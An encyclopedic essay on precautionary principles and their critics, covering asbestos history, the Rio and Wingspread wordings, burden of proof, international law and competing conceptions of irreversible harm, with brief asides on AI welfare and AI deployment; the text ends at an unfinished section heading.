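# Precautionary principles based on irreversible or catastrophic harm, and their critics

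## What is a precautionary principle?

A precautionary principle is a rule that calls for or permits guarding against a harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. Governments began writing such rules into environmental agreements in the 1980s, and have since included them in agreements on the ozone layer, biodiversity and climate change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural for that reason. Critics have called these rules vague and unscientific, and also paralysing, because doing nothing carries risks too.

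### Asbestos

Commercial mining of white asbestos began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man who had spent ten years in the carding room of an asbestos works. The man said that ten people had been working there when he arrived and that he was the only one still alive. Gee and Greenberg point out that nobody checked his story (*Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, 2001). Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now trying to control the dust, so the disease was less likely to occur, and the inquiry left asbestos disease off its list of industrial diseases. The Factory Department investigated again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence for further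 action. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first large study of asbestos workers, published in 1930, examined 363 people. It found asbestosis, a lung disease, in 66 percent of those with twenty years or more in the job and in nobody with less than four. Britain introduced dust controls the next year. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and in 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause mesothelioma, which took about forty years on average to appear. By the time Britain's full ban took effect in 1999, many people who would later fall ill had already breathed in the dust. A forecast from that year was for about 250,000 mesothelioma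 cases in the European Union over the following 35 years.

Gee and Greenberg call the underlying problem the "latency lacuna". Factories keep reducing their dust, so the evidence available at any date concerns conditions decades earlier, and somebody can always reply that today's lower exposures are safe. Studies cannot settle the point for another twenty to forty years, by which time the exposure has already happened.

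Not all of this history supports precaution. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, from a study for Greenpeace, that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims. But most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, so the estimate measures the harm from ignoring proof, not from waiting for it. The British rules of 1931 led to two prosecutions in 37 years, and a principle about uncertainty wouldn't have improved enforcement. The history relevant to precaution is mainly from before 1930. The Agency also chose its cases from among well-known hazards, so they don't show how often early warnings turn out to be false.

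### Three adjustable parts

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, build on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same skeleton under every version. A harm condition fixes how bad the threatened harm must be. A knowledge condition fixes how much evidence of the threat is needed. When both hold, the principle prescribes a remedy. Changing any of these gives a different principle, and the differences are large. Here are four settings with the dates at which, on a rough reading of Gee and Greenberg's history, each would have applied to asbestos in Britain:

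| Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm to health | Harm is possible | Ban | 1898 or earlier |
| Serious or irreversible harm | Reasonable grounds for suspicion | Ventilation and a survey of workers' health | 1898 to 1911 |
| Serious or irreversible harm | A systematic study showing the harm | Dust limits and compensation | 1930 |
| Deaths on a catastrophic scale | Some scientific evidence | Ban | Early 1960s |

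The principle in the third row is hardly precautionary. Turner and Hartzell warn about this problem, where a knowledge condition can be so strict that the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. The principle in the fourth row has a lenient knowledge condition but still applies late, because in 1906 the reported deaths numbered in the dozens and few people would have called that a catastrophe.

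Remedies vary as much as the conditions do. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. Some principles require a precaution, while others only permit it. The philosopher Daniel Steel treats the parts of a principle as adjustable from case to case. His *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) gives two versions with the same harm condition, irreversible harm. One bans an activity if such harm is merely possible, while the other requires some scientific evidence and then calls only for a substitute, if one is feasible.

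Principles with the same structure also appear outside environmental law. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes one that underlies much work on AI welfare: if an AI has a significant probability of being sentient, people should take relatively cheap measures to minimise its suffering. The weak point is the knowledge condition, because someone has to judge whether the probability is above the threshold, and the paper argues that nobody can yet do so with confidence.

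### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists distinguish three situations in which proof is lacking. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes of an action and can assign probabilities to them. Under *uncertainty*, they know the outcomes, but the probabilities are missing or imprecise. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

The European Environment Agency classes asbestos as a case of risk since 1965. It classes antibiotics in animal feed as a case of uncertainty since 1969, because scientists knew that people might come to carry resistant bacteria but not how likely this was. It also classes chlorofluorocarbons, the synthetic chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, as a case of ignorance until 1974, and mesothelioma from asbestos as one until 1959. One substance can fall under two headings at once. For example, a British official in 1931 had decent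 figures on asbestosis but didn't know that asbestos dust also caused mesothelioma.

The three-part structure is hard to apply under ignorance, because nobody can check whether an unimagined harm meets a harm condition. The Agency suggests watching for indirect signs, such as a chemical's tendency to persist in the environment or build up in living things. It also suggests monitoring for a long time and avoiding dependence on a single technology. Precaution against a known harm can also reduce unforeseen ones. Gee and Greenberg note that stricter control of asbestosis would have reduced the cancers that nobody had foreseen. In practice, most decisions fall between the textbook categories. Regulators tend to have a rough idea of how likely an outcome is, but not enough information to give a precise probability.

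### Choosing, believing and deciding how to decide

Some precautionary principles are rules for choosing an action. The best known is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Even with such rules, the advice to "be careful" doesn't settle which action to choose, as an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows. A lake is dying, and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. One group of experts thinks the chemical will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die regardless. The chemical also does some harm to land animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake is scored at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, adding the chemical gives −5, −5 and −17 under the three opinions, while doing nothing gives −12, 0 and −12.

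Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst result is −12 and the chemical's is −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best available result under each opinion and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for the chemical and 7 for doing nothing, so the rule picks the chemical. Each rule has defenders who consider it the correct reading of precaution.

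Other principles concern what to believe, or at least what to assume. A researcher can report a danger that does not exist (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative). Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives, because later work builds on the findings they accept. Several philosophers argue that regulators should guard more against false negatives, since wrongly believing a substance safe may kill people. Critics reply that weighing evidence this way will distort our beliefs about the world. Practice in toxicology suggests that regulators could avoid this problem by making cautious assumptions without believing them. To set an acceptable dose for humans, toxicologists take a dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100. They need not believe that humans are a hundred times more sensitive, because the factor is only a default until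 better data replace it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) similarly assigns the principle to the officials who manage risks and distinguishes it from the caution that scientists apply to their data.

A principle can also govern how people reach a decision, including which arguments they may use, whom they must consult, and which alternatives they must examine. Such a rule may leave the final choice entirely open. Steel defends an account in which the principle serves all of these functions, but many authors have only one in mind. An objection to a rule for choosing actions may not apply to a rule about which arguments people may use.

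### The Wingspread wording and the burden of proof

Two short texts illustrate much of the range of precautionary principles. Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as grounds for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. At a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on the second text. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), it calls for precautions against "threats of harm to human health or the environment" without waiting for science to fully establish cause and effect.

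Wingspread is stronger than Rio in nearly every part. It applies to any harm, whereas Rio requires serious or irreversible damage. It calls for precautions, while Rio only removes an excuse for not taking them. It also drops Rio's limit to cost-effective measures and requires an "open, informed and democratic" process that examines the full range of alternatives, including "no action".

Commentators sometimes describe the Wingspread statement as stricter than it is. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, class it among versions under which the mere possibility of severe damage justifies measures, normally prohibitions, whatever the cost. The statement mentions neither prohibitions nor cost. Turner and Hartzell seem more accurate in objecting that its wording leaves the harm, the evidence and the remedy undefined, and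 does not settle who should pay for the precautions.

The most disputed sentence puts the "burden of proof" on whoever wants to carry out an activity, rather than on the public. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the older practice, a product stayed on the market until somebody showed it was harmful, whereas reversing the burden keeps it off the market until its maker has shown it is safe.

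Reversing the burden of proof changes who must produce the evidence, but it doesn't determine how much they must produce. Some critics have nonetheless taken it as a demand for certainty, which no maker could meet and which would halt all progress. The Network encouraged that reading when it announced the statement, writing that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". But the European Environment Agency describes standards of proof ranging from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal law, and a regulator can set a reversed burden at any level. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes reversal to mean proof of safety up to a threshold. European law already works this way for products that need approval before sale. Authorities treat them as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show otherwise. However,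 the European Commission refuses to make this a general rule, and it distinguishes precaution from a search for zero risk.

One practical argument for reversing the burden of proof is that whoever must prove something has a reason to investigate it. This argument does not depend on any view about caution. When the American physician Irving Selikoff wanted to study asbestos workers in the early 1960s, he was refused access to company records and had to use trade union records. If the right to sell asbestos had depended on evidence of safety, the companies would have had a reason to do such studies themselves. A reversed burden also gives companies a reason to produce studies that favor their products, so someone independent would still have to check the results.

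### Why irreversibility and catastrophe

Almost every activity threatens some harm to somebody, so a principle that set no minimum level of harm would apply nearly everywhere. Drafters needed a way to pick out the cases that deserve special treatment, and Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar observe that the usual criteria are severity and irreversibility. Irreversibility matters because societies manage most technologies by trial and error, which works only while errors can be corrected. The European Environment Agency describes how, with asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, decades of unstoppable consequences were already on their way before anyone could have acted to prevent them. Catastrophe matters because a large enough loss may likewise leave nobody able to recover and do better. A harm can also be irreversible without being catastrophic, such as one worker's asbestosis. The same reasoning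 now appears in instructions for AI models, such as the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), under which a model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for lower variance where its own actions might have irreversible consequences.

Whether to deploy an AI system in the first place is a separate decision. If a developer can withdraw a system and undo its main effects without too great a loss, the usual reason for precaution seems not to apply, and trying the system out may be the best way to learn about it. But withdrawing a technology does not by itself undo its effects. Asbestos-related diseases still kill at least 5,000 people a year in Britain, long after the 1999 ban, according to official figures that Prospect reports. Which precautionary principle, if any, can guide decisions about reversible AI deployments depends partly on how well anyone can tell beforehand that a deployment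 is reversible.

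## What does the Rio Declaration's wording require?

Governments adopted the 27 principles of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) at a conference in Rio de Janeiro that June. The Declaration is not a treaty, but many later treaties borrow the wording of Principle 15. The first of its two sentences calls on states to apply "the precautionary approach" widely and "according to their capabilities". The Declaration does not define that approach, so its content has to come from the second sentence. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

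### Phrase by phrase

The drafters joined "serious" and "irreversible" with "or", so either property is enough. An oil spill that the sea will break down within ten years counts if it is serious. The loss of a moss that grows only on one roadside bank also counts because it is irreversible, even if hardly anyone would notice. Read and O'Riordan, in *The precautionary principle under fire*, call the wording "slightly unfortunate" for this reason and suggest "serious, especially if irreversible". They also offer the defence that perhaps no truly irreversible change is truly trivial. This seems wrong as a general claim, because every felled tree is gone for good. It is more persuasive for species, since nobody can predict everything a species might be good for.

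Whether the term "cost-effective" rules out measures to save the moss depends on what it means. Economists usually call a measure cost-effective if it reaches a given goal at the lowest cost, whether or not the goal is worth reaching. In that sense, the term only obliges officials to save the moss cheaply. In everyday speech, a cost-effective measure is one whose benefits justify its cost, and this meaning would exclude trivial harms. However, estimating the benefits of preventing a harm requires knowing roughly how likely the harm is. If nobody knows, opponents of a measure can still use uncertainty to argue for delay, by saying that its benefits haven't been shown to justify its cost.

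The word "full" makes the exclusion narrow. A minister who wants to wait because the danger isn't proved beyond all doubt breaks the rule, but one who wants to wait because the only evidence is one small study in rats may not, since that objection is about having very little evidence. Rio's knowledge condition therefore bars states from insisting on certainty, but it doesn't set how much evidence turns a suspicion into a "threat".

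The wording also leaves unclear whether states can cite uncertainty at all as a reason for inaction. Read literally, it forbids this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder reading, on which Rio rules out only arguments for inaction that rest *solely* on uncertainty. An official could then cite uncertainty alongside another reason, such as high cost.

The phrase "according to their capabilities" allows poorer states to do less. Principle 11 of the Declaration makes a similar allowance, which states that some countries' standards may impose "unwarranted economic and social cost" on others. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the United Nations' International Court of Justice also accepted that a state without the means to obtain scientific information, or to act on it properly, may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. But it held that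 limited means cannot justify "undue delay or a general exemption", and that a country must do more as it develops.

Even when all these conditions hold, the Rio wording doesn't require any particular measure. Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a pesticide that may be wiping out wild bees. It can still wait because farmers have no substitute or because it has no inspectors to enforce a restriction, but not merely because the science is unsettled. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, reaches a similar conclusion. Under Rio, uncertainty about accidents or misuse is no reason to ignore those dangers, but the wording wouldn't necessarily rule the experiments out.

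### Two texts that go further

Some drafters have added the instruction that Rio lacks. Article 3.3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, also from 1992, begins by stating that the parties "should take precautionary measures" against the causes of climate change. A version of Rio's sentence follows, with "should" in place of "shall". The convention also calls for cost-effective policies, which it explains as securing global benefits at the lowest possible cost, so the economists' meaning of "cost-effective" seems to be the right one there at least. Governments still have to decide which measures to take and how much to spend on them.

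San Francisco's 2003 ordinance goes further than Rio. It covers damage to "people or nature", while Rio mentions only the environment. Under the ordinance, uncertainty is not "sufficient reason" to postpone cost-effective measures, so officials may give it some weight but can't postpone them for that reason alone. The city must also choose the alternative that poses the least potential threat to human health and natural systems.

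The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Examination of the San Francisco precautionary principle ordinance* (2004) explains that in ordinary risk assessment, officials set a limit on acceptable harm and check whether a product falls within it. In San Francisco, officials could still reject a product within the limit in favor of a safer one. They must also consider costs, but the instruction to choose the least threatening alternative gives costs no role. The City of Berkeley uses an almost identical sentence about uncertainty but omits "cost effective."

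San Francisco's instruction is much stronger than Rio's, but the city gave it almost no legal force. The ordinance only "encourages" city staff to consider the principle (City and County of San Francisco, 2003). It places no specific duties on them, and nobody can rely on it to win damages or a court order.

### Is the wording trivial?

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein put Rio among the weak versions of precaution. He then considered these versions "unobjectionable and important", since people pay every day to avoid hazards that are far from certain and he saw no reason why governments shouldn't do the same. By 2005, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was calling them trivial because they tell governments not to wait for absolute proof, and in his view everybody already complies with that.

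The philosopher Catriona McKinnon takes a weak principle to mean only that precautions are permissible, and objects that everyone could comply with it without ever taking any precautions. Another philosopher, Martin Peterson, similarly argues that a principle has no content unless it specifies precisely what to do for every set of information a decision-maker might have.

Peterson's standard seems too demanding. A rule that juries must ignore hearsay doesn't tell them which verdict to reach, but it changes some verdicts. McKinnon's complaint doesn't quite fit Rio, which doesn't merely permit action but forbids governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. A similar complaint does apply, though, because a government that wants to wait can cite cost instead. So the Rio wording probably matters most where officials must give reasons and someone else, such as a court, can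 check whether those reasons are sound.

Steel's more ambitious reply is that Rio expresses a rule about which decision rules officials may use. He argues that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, so officials should not rely on a method that leads to inaction whenever information is missing. The standard example is cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results and compares the total with the cost of prevention. If the probability of a harm is unknown, the analyst either leaves the harm out or waits for more research. Steel's rule would place a real restriction on governments by requiring them to use a different method in such cases.

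The restriction may be smaller than it looks, because an analyst can always guess the probabilities. Greg Bognar, a philosopher who thinks precautionary principles are redundant, would treat all the outcomes as equally likely when there is too little information to assign better probabilities. The usual reply, from Sven Ove Hansson's work, is that acting as if such probabilities were known creates an "illusion of control". That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but even invented probabilities keep the harm in the calculation. Cost-benefit analysis done this way doesn't stall when information is missing, so it appears to pass Steel's test.

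Steel's account starts with the rule against inaction, which doesn't pick out any precaution. Officials then choose a safety target and treat failure to meet it as the harm condition. Next, they adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the principle consistent, so that it doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. If several precautions remain, they take the cheapest. One result that Steel favours, quoted in Boyer-Kassem's *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?* (2016), is that governments should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it could lead to catastrophe.

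### Late precaution and excessive precaution

Sunstein's objection depends on the factual claim that everyone already complies. The usual evidence against this claim is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 2001 volume and its 2013 successor for many cases in which there was some evidence of harm, but people argued against regulation because the link had not been irrefutably proved. The Agency tends to choose famous hazards, but that matters little here because a few counterexamples are enough to refute a claim about everyone.

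Asbestos fits the Rio wording poorly, however. The British officials who took no further action in 1912 and 1917 said there was too little evidence, not that they lacked full certainty, and a literal reading of Rio allows inaction for that reason. Sunstein may therefore be right that few regulators openly demand certainty. If so, the record supports a broader rule like Steel's, which drops the word "full", better than it supports the Rio wording.

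The removal of lead from petrol in Britain is an example of acting on incomplete evidence. According to Read and O'Riordan, the case for removing it in the early 1980s contradicted the accepted view of eminent health scientists, who had come to seem too close to the car and oil industries. Campaigners feared that exhaust fumes were lowering children's intelligence, particularly in poor areas with heavy traffic. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution reported on the issue in 1983. Read and O'Riordan suggest that removing lead may also have contributed to the later fall in crime, in which case the benefits were far greater than anyone expected. The effect on crime would have been a lucky result of the original decision.

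Cases of late action can't show by themselves that governments need a precautionary principle, because governments might be making the opposite mistake just as often. Steel starts from the premise that a systematic pattern of serious errors of one type calls for a corrective, so he also examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution. Many involved no regulation, and in the rest it was mostly very limited, did little damage and was fairly easy to reverse. For example, American products containing the artificial sweetener saccharin carried a warning label, which was cheap to print and remove even if it was unnecessary.

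He concludes that long and costly delays are common, whereas "rushes to unnecessary and seriously harmful environmental regulation are relatively rare". He attributes this partly to politics. The gains from an activity often come soon and go to an influential party, while the harms are uncertain or fall on people who are far away or not yet born. Delay is the more likely error when those who would benefit from it are better organised than those it would hurt.

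Critics chose the examples of excessive precaution, and presumably chose strong ones, which helps Steel's argument. But critics also argue that precaution stifles innovations that would have made people safer. A review of regulations with visible effects will tend to miss this harm, because an invention that never reaches the market leaves no identifiable victims for historians to count. Boyer-Kassem also objects that the evidence comes from health and environmental laws, while Steel sometimes applies the principle much more widely. Finding out whether financial regulators, for example, also tend to act too late would require a separate historical study.

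### Precaution in international law

In its communication of February 2000, the European Commission called precaution a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". It traced the principle from the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 through Rio and the conventions on climate and biodiversity to a protocol on genetically modified organisms, agreed five days before the communication. It also relied on the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which never uses the term but allows members to adopt provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient. Members that do so must look for better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time.

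The Commission had a stake in the matter, since it was asserting the European Community's right to set its own level of protection in trade disputes. It also took a modest view of what the principle demands, holding that a decision to do nothing "may be a response in its own right" and that funding research or warning the public can count as precaution.

International judges have been slower to treat precaution as general law. A rule normally binds states that never signed a treaty containing it only if it is part of customary international law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as legally required. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the many treaties echoing Principle 15 had "initiated a trend" towards making precaution customary law. The full tribunal repeated this remark in its climate opinion, ITLOS (2024),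 but didn't say that the trend was complete.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't mention precaution, but the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that precaution is implicit in the convention's definition of pollution, which includes potential harmful effects. States therefore "must apply the precautionary approach" when they regulate marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The tribunal tied this to due diligence, a duty to make every reasonable effort without guaranteeing the result. In its view, a state breaches that duty if it disregards the risks of activities under its control, even if the evidence on their probability and severity is insufficient.

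The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in July 2025. It recognised a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, but treated precaution as one of the "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying such rules, which are not "standalone obligations" within the climate treaties. A claim against a state would therefore probably have to rest on the duty of prevention, with precaution helping to determine how much care that duty requires. This can make a practical difference, because the Court agreed with the seabed chamber that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". That phrase sets a minimum level of evidence, which Rio's knowledge condition lacks. The Court also restated Rio more broadly than its drafters wrote it, saying that states should not "refrain from or delay" preventive action in the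 face of scientific uncertainty, without limiting this to a lack of *full* certainty.

Both opinions are advisory, so they don't bind states as a judgment in a dispute would. Climate change was also an easy case for a rule about uncertainty. The International Court of Justice considered the risk of significant harm to the climate "indisputably established", and ITLOS described the threatened damage to the sea as "serious and irreversible". Neither had to decide how weak an indication of danger can be and still count as plausible, or whether irreversible damage is enough when it isn't serious.

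## When does a harm count as irreversible?

Rio's wording applies to irreversible damage even when the damage isn't serious, so its scope depends on what counts as irreversible. Taken literally, everything is irreversible, because time runs only one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Likewise, if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is permanently lost.

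Whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. Suppose a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May. Nobody can later change how the land was used that May, but workers can remove the highway. Opponents of the highway can use the first description and supporters the second without either side saying anything false.

A definition of irreversibility can also be so strict that no change qualifies. Pols and Romijn (2013) point out in *Irreversible Social Change* that with enough time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of any change. A useful definition has to count some changes as irreversible, but not all.

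In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. For each sense, he asks what it applies to and whether it only describes a change or also evaluates it. The thermodynamic sense is too broad for policy, because no real physical process is completely reversible. The medical sense is narrower but still unclear. In *The reversibility of death*, Cole argues that "irreversible" is ambiguous even in definitions of death as the irreversible loss of brain function. It might mean, for example, that no doctor could ever restore the function, or only that no doctor can today.

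### How long, how costly and for whom

Environmentalists usually call a harm irreversible when people cannot restore the earlier state within a relevant period, or can do so only at very great cost. This makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, assesses it by how long the effects last, how much it costs to undo them, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost.

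Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on the period considered. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In its fifth assessment report, the Panel called a change irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself. In its sixth report, the Panel instead compared the recovery time with "the time scale of interest". Suppose a hot summer kills a coral reef, which then takes thirty years to regrow. The change is irreversible under the older definition. Under the newer one, it is reversible for a planner thinking about the next few centuries but probably not for a fisherman aged sixty. Both definitions cover only natural recovery, not anything people might do to restore the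 reef.

Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific papers in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part, and found that 74.7 percent didn't define either term. Climate scientists tended to give a timescale that matters to human societies, while ecologists were often vague. Some authors used "irreversible" for changes that are permanent only on a human timescale, and others for final events such as extinction. Even extinction may not be final, because some people claim that "de-extinction" technologies could reverse it. A regulator who reads that some damage is irreversible may therefore have to ask the scientists whether they mean it will last a century or forever. The reviewers also consider irreversibility a "thick" concept, meaning that it both describes a change and evaluates it, usually as bad.

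Pols and Romijn add that a change is always irreversible *for* a particular party. They require that the change is likely to last for that party's lifetime or longer, and that the party cannot get the means to undo it. The change must also destroy something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or create something with no equivalent. Their main example is the 99-year leases the Tanzanian government gave foreign investors. The country will get the land back, but the farmers who used it will have died by then.

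This definition deals well with the tennis player, who can work another afternoon. It also implies that the same damage can be irreversible for a poor village and reversible for a rich town, which seems right, since the village will have to live with the damage. In *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (2017), Pols and Romijn note that one loss can make the next one harder to reverse, because a community that has lost its savings has less to spend on repairs. Under this definition, a company could also make some harms reversible by setting aside enough money in advance for the people it might affect.

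### Wisdom teeth and small forests

Permanence alone is not a reason for special precautions. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but doesn't call for a precautionary principle, and he says much the same about losing an extremely small forest with no wildlife. The political theorist Kai Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, asks why people worry much more about losing the Great Barrier Reef than about filling in a local pond, when the pond may be just as impossible to recover. Some permanent changes are even good, such as those from education.

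One response is to treat permanence as something that makes a harm more serious. Air pollution that kills 200 people is worse than air pollution that makes 200 people temporarily ill, partly because the dead do not recover. Sunstein calls irreversibility in this role "a kind of amplifier". He concludes that a principle about irreversible harm would then be part of a principle about catastrophic or significant harm, and so not especially distinctive.

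If that is correct, the words "or irreversible" in the Rio Declaration add little, because a serious permanent harm already qualifies as serious and a trivial one shouldn't qualify at all. But permanence can be what makes a harm serious. A bad smell from a factory is a nuisance if it lasts a week, but a serious harm to the neighbours if it never goes away.

### Costs that nobody can recover

Economists who study investment call a cost irreversible, or sunk, when whoever pays it can't get the money back. Advertising is a standard example. Buying a bond is reversible because the investor can sell it, and buying office computers is somewhere in between because they resell for much less than they cost. A sunk cost may be small, but an investor who pays it gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed the decision. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

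In the case of the Alaskan oil, a government that waits five years loses five years of income, but it can still decide to drill. If it drills now, it can't recover the cost of the wells, and it may not be able to restore the land. Both choices involve a loss that nobody can recover, but only drilling closes off the alternative. Whether a choice leaves the others open is therefore a better test than whether it has permanent effects, since every choice has some.

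Irreversibility can count against environmental protection as well as for it. A power company that installs equipment to remove a pollutant can't get its money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. Sunstein therefore writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". On climate change, Judge Richard Posner argued for early cuts in emissions because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for so long, while some other writers argued for delay because money spent on cuts can't be recovered. Sunstein thinks the answer depends on how large and how likely the losses are on each side, and that here they justify greater investment in reducing emissions.

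### Losses without a substitute

Sunstein thinks the economic account leaves something out. When people call the extinction of tigers irreversible, they mean that tigers are unique and that people don't value them the way they value money, not only that the loss would be great or would close off options. Philosophers call such goods *incommensurable* with money, because no single scale measures both. This doesn't make tigers infinitely valuable. Parents, for example, don't think of a child as equivalent to a sum of money, but they still take only some of the precautions that could protect their children.

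A substitute is different from compensation. Pols and Romijn borrow an example in which a loaf of bread compensates for the loss of a glass of water but doesn't replace it, because you can't drink bread. In another of their examples, a new pair of escargot tongs is a good substitute for a broken pair, because most people value the tongs only for what they do. A community that has lost a sacred grove is unlikely to accept newly planted trees as a substitute. This is one objection to the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, which allows the destruction of an ecosystem if someone preserves or increases biodiversity elsewhere.

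Every object is unique in some respect, so this account could make every loss irreversible again. Pols and Romijn try to prevent this by including only things that the affected party "has reason to consider" irreplaceable. But somebody still has to judge which reasons are good, and a developer and a villager may well disagree about whether the grove is irreplaceable.

Spiekermann offers a reason for caution that doesn't require settling such disputes. Nobody knows what distant generations will value, so destroying something now may deprive them of an option that matters more to them than to anyone alive today. This brings uniqueness close to option value, but the two differ because option value depends on the prospect of learning something. If people somehow knew exactly how much tigers would matter to every future generation, they would gain nothing by waiting for more information, but extinction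 would still destroy something with no substitute.

### Irreparable harm in court

American courts face a similar problem when they decide on preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that stop someone from acting until the court has heard the full case. The person asking for one must show that they are likely to suffer "irreparable harm" without it. As with the wisdom tooth, an irreparable but trivial harm is not enough.

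For years, some federal appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable and that an injunction should normally follow. They made an exception where the injunction would do irreparable damage, for example by closing a logging road that crews needed to remove diseased trees. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. It still described environmental injury as "often permanent or at least of long duration" and said that money could seldom remedy it adequately. Sunstein takes the remark about money, which the Court didn't explain, as an implicit recognition of incommensurability.

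In a 1989 opinion, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, described a different kind of irreversibility. Federal law requires officials to study the environmental effects of certain projects before going ahead. Breyer argued that skipping the study does harm by raising the risk of a bad decision, and that this harm may be irreparable because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have already built. His point was that officials often let sunk costs influence them, though in economic theory a sensible decision-maker would ignore them. A project can therefore be irreversible in practice even if it would be easy to undo, as might happen with an AI system that a hospital has come to rely on.

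More recent legal writing has moved closer to the economists. Brooks (2023) argues that preliminary hearings are special because the court will get to reconsider its decision, not because of uncertainty, and that judges should therefore consider the option value of each temporary order. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), Sunstein similarly describes the irreversible-harm principle as paying a premium to preserve the status quo while new information arrives. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) objects that courts consider irreversible losses from a mistaken ruling but ignore irreversible gains.

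The courts also show how the label can become too broad. *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"* (Yaradi, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court now treats the government as irreparably harmed whenever a district court blocks one of its actions. The Court introduced this idea in 2012 and expanded it in 2025. It is true in the sense that a government can't recover the weeks in which its policy was on hold, but an afternoon of tennis can't be recovered either. A requirement that the government always meets can't help a judge tell its urgent requests from the rest.

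### What the principle then demands

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to let a builder drain a marsh for houses. The marsh holds back floods, saving the town £1 million a year in damage. If the council could restore the marsh within ten years, draining it would cost the town up to £10 million in flood damage, plus the cost of restoration. If the marsh could never recover, the damage over a century would come to £100 million, without discounting later years. If the council treats irreversibility as an aspect of seriousness, it compares the larger figure with the benefits of the houses and has no special reason to wait.

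On the sunk-cost reading, even permanent damage gives the council a reason to wait only if it expects to learn something in the meantime. If a survey of how much water the marsh holds is due in two years, the council might refuse permission for now, even though its best estimate today slightly favours building. It would go two years without the houses to keep the choice open.

If the concern is that the marsh is unique, the council has no figure to add. It should instead consider what the marsh means to the people who live beside it and whether a new marsh elsewhere would replace it, though it may still approve the houses. Sunstein accepts that this conception is hard to put into practice and that it does not point to any particular version of the irreversible-harm principle. It can change how officials think about a loss, but a council could deliberate properly and still drain every marsh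 in the district.

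## How much is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

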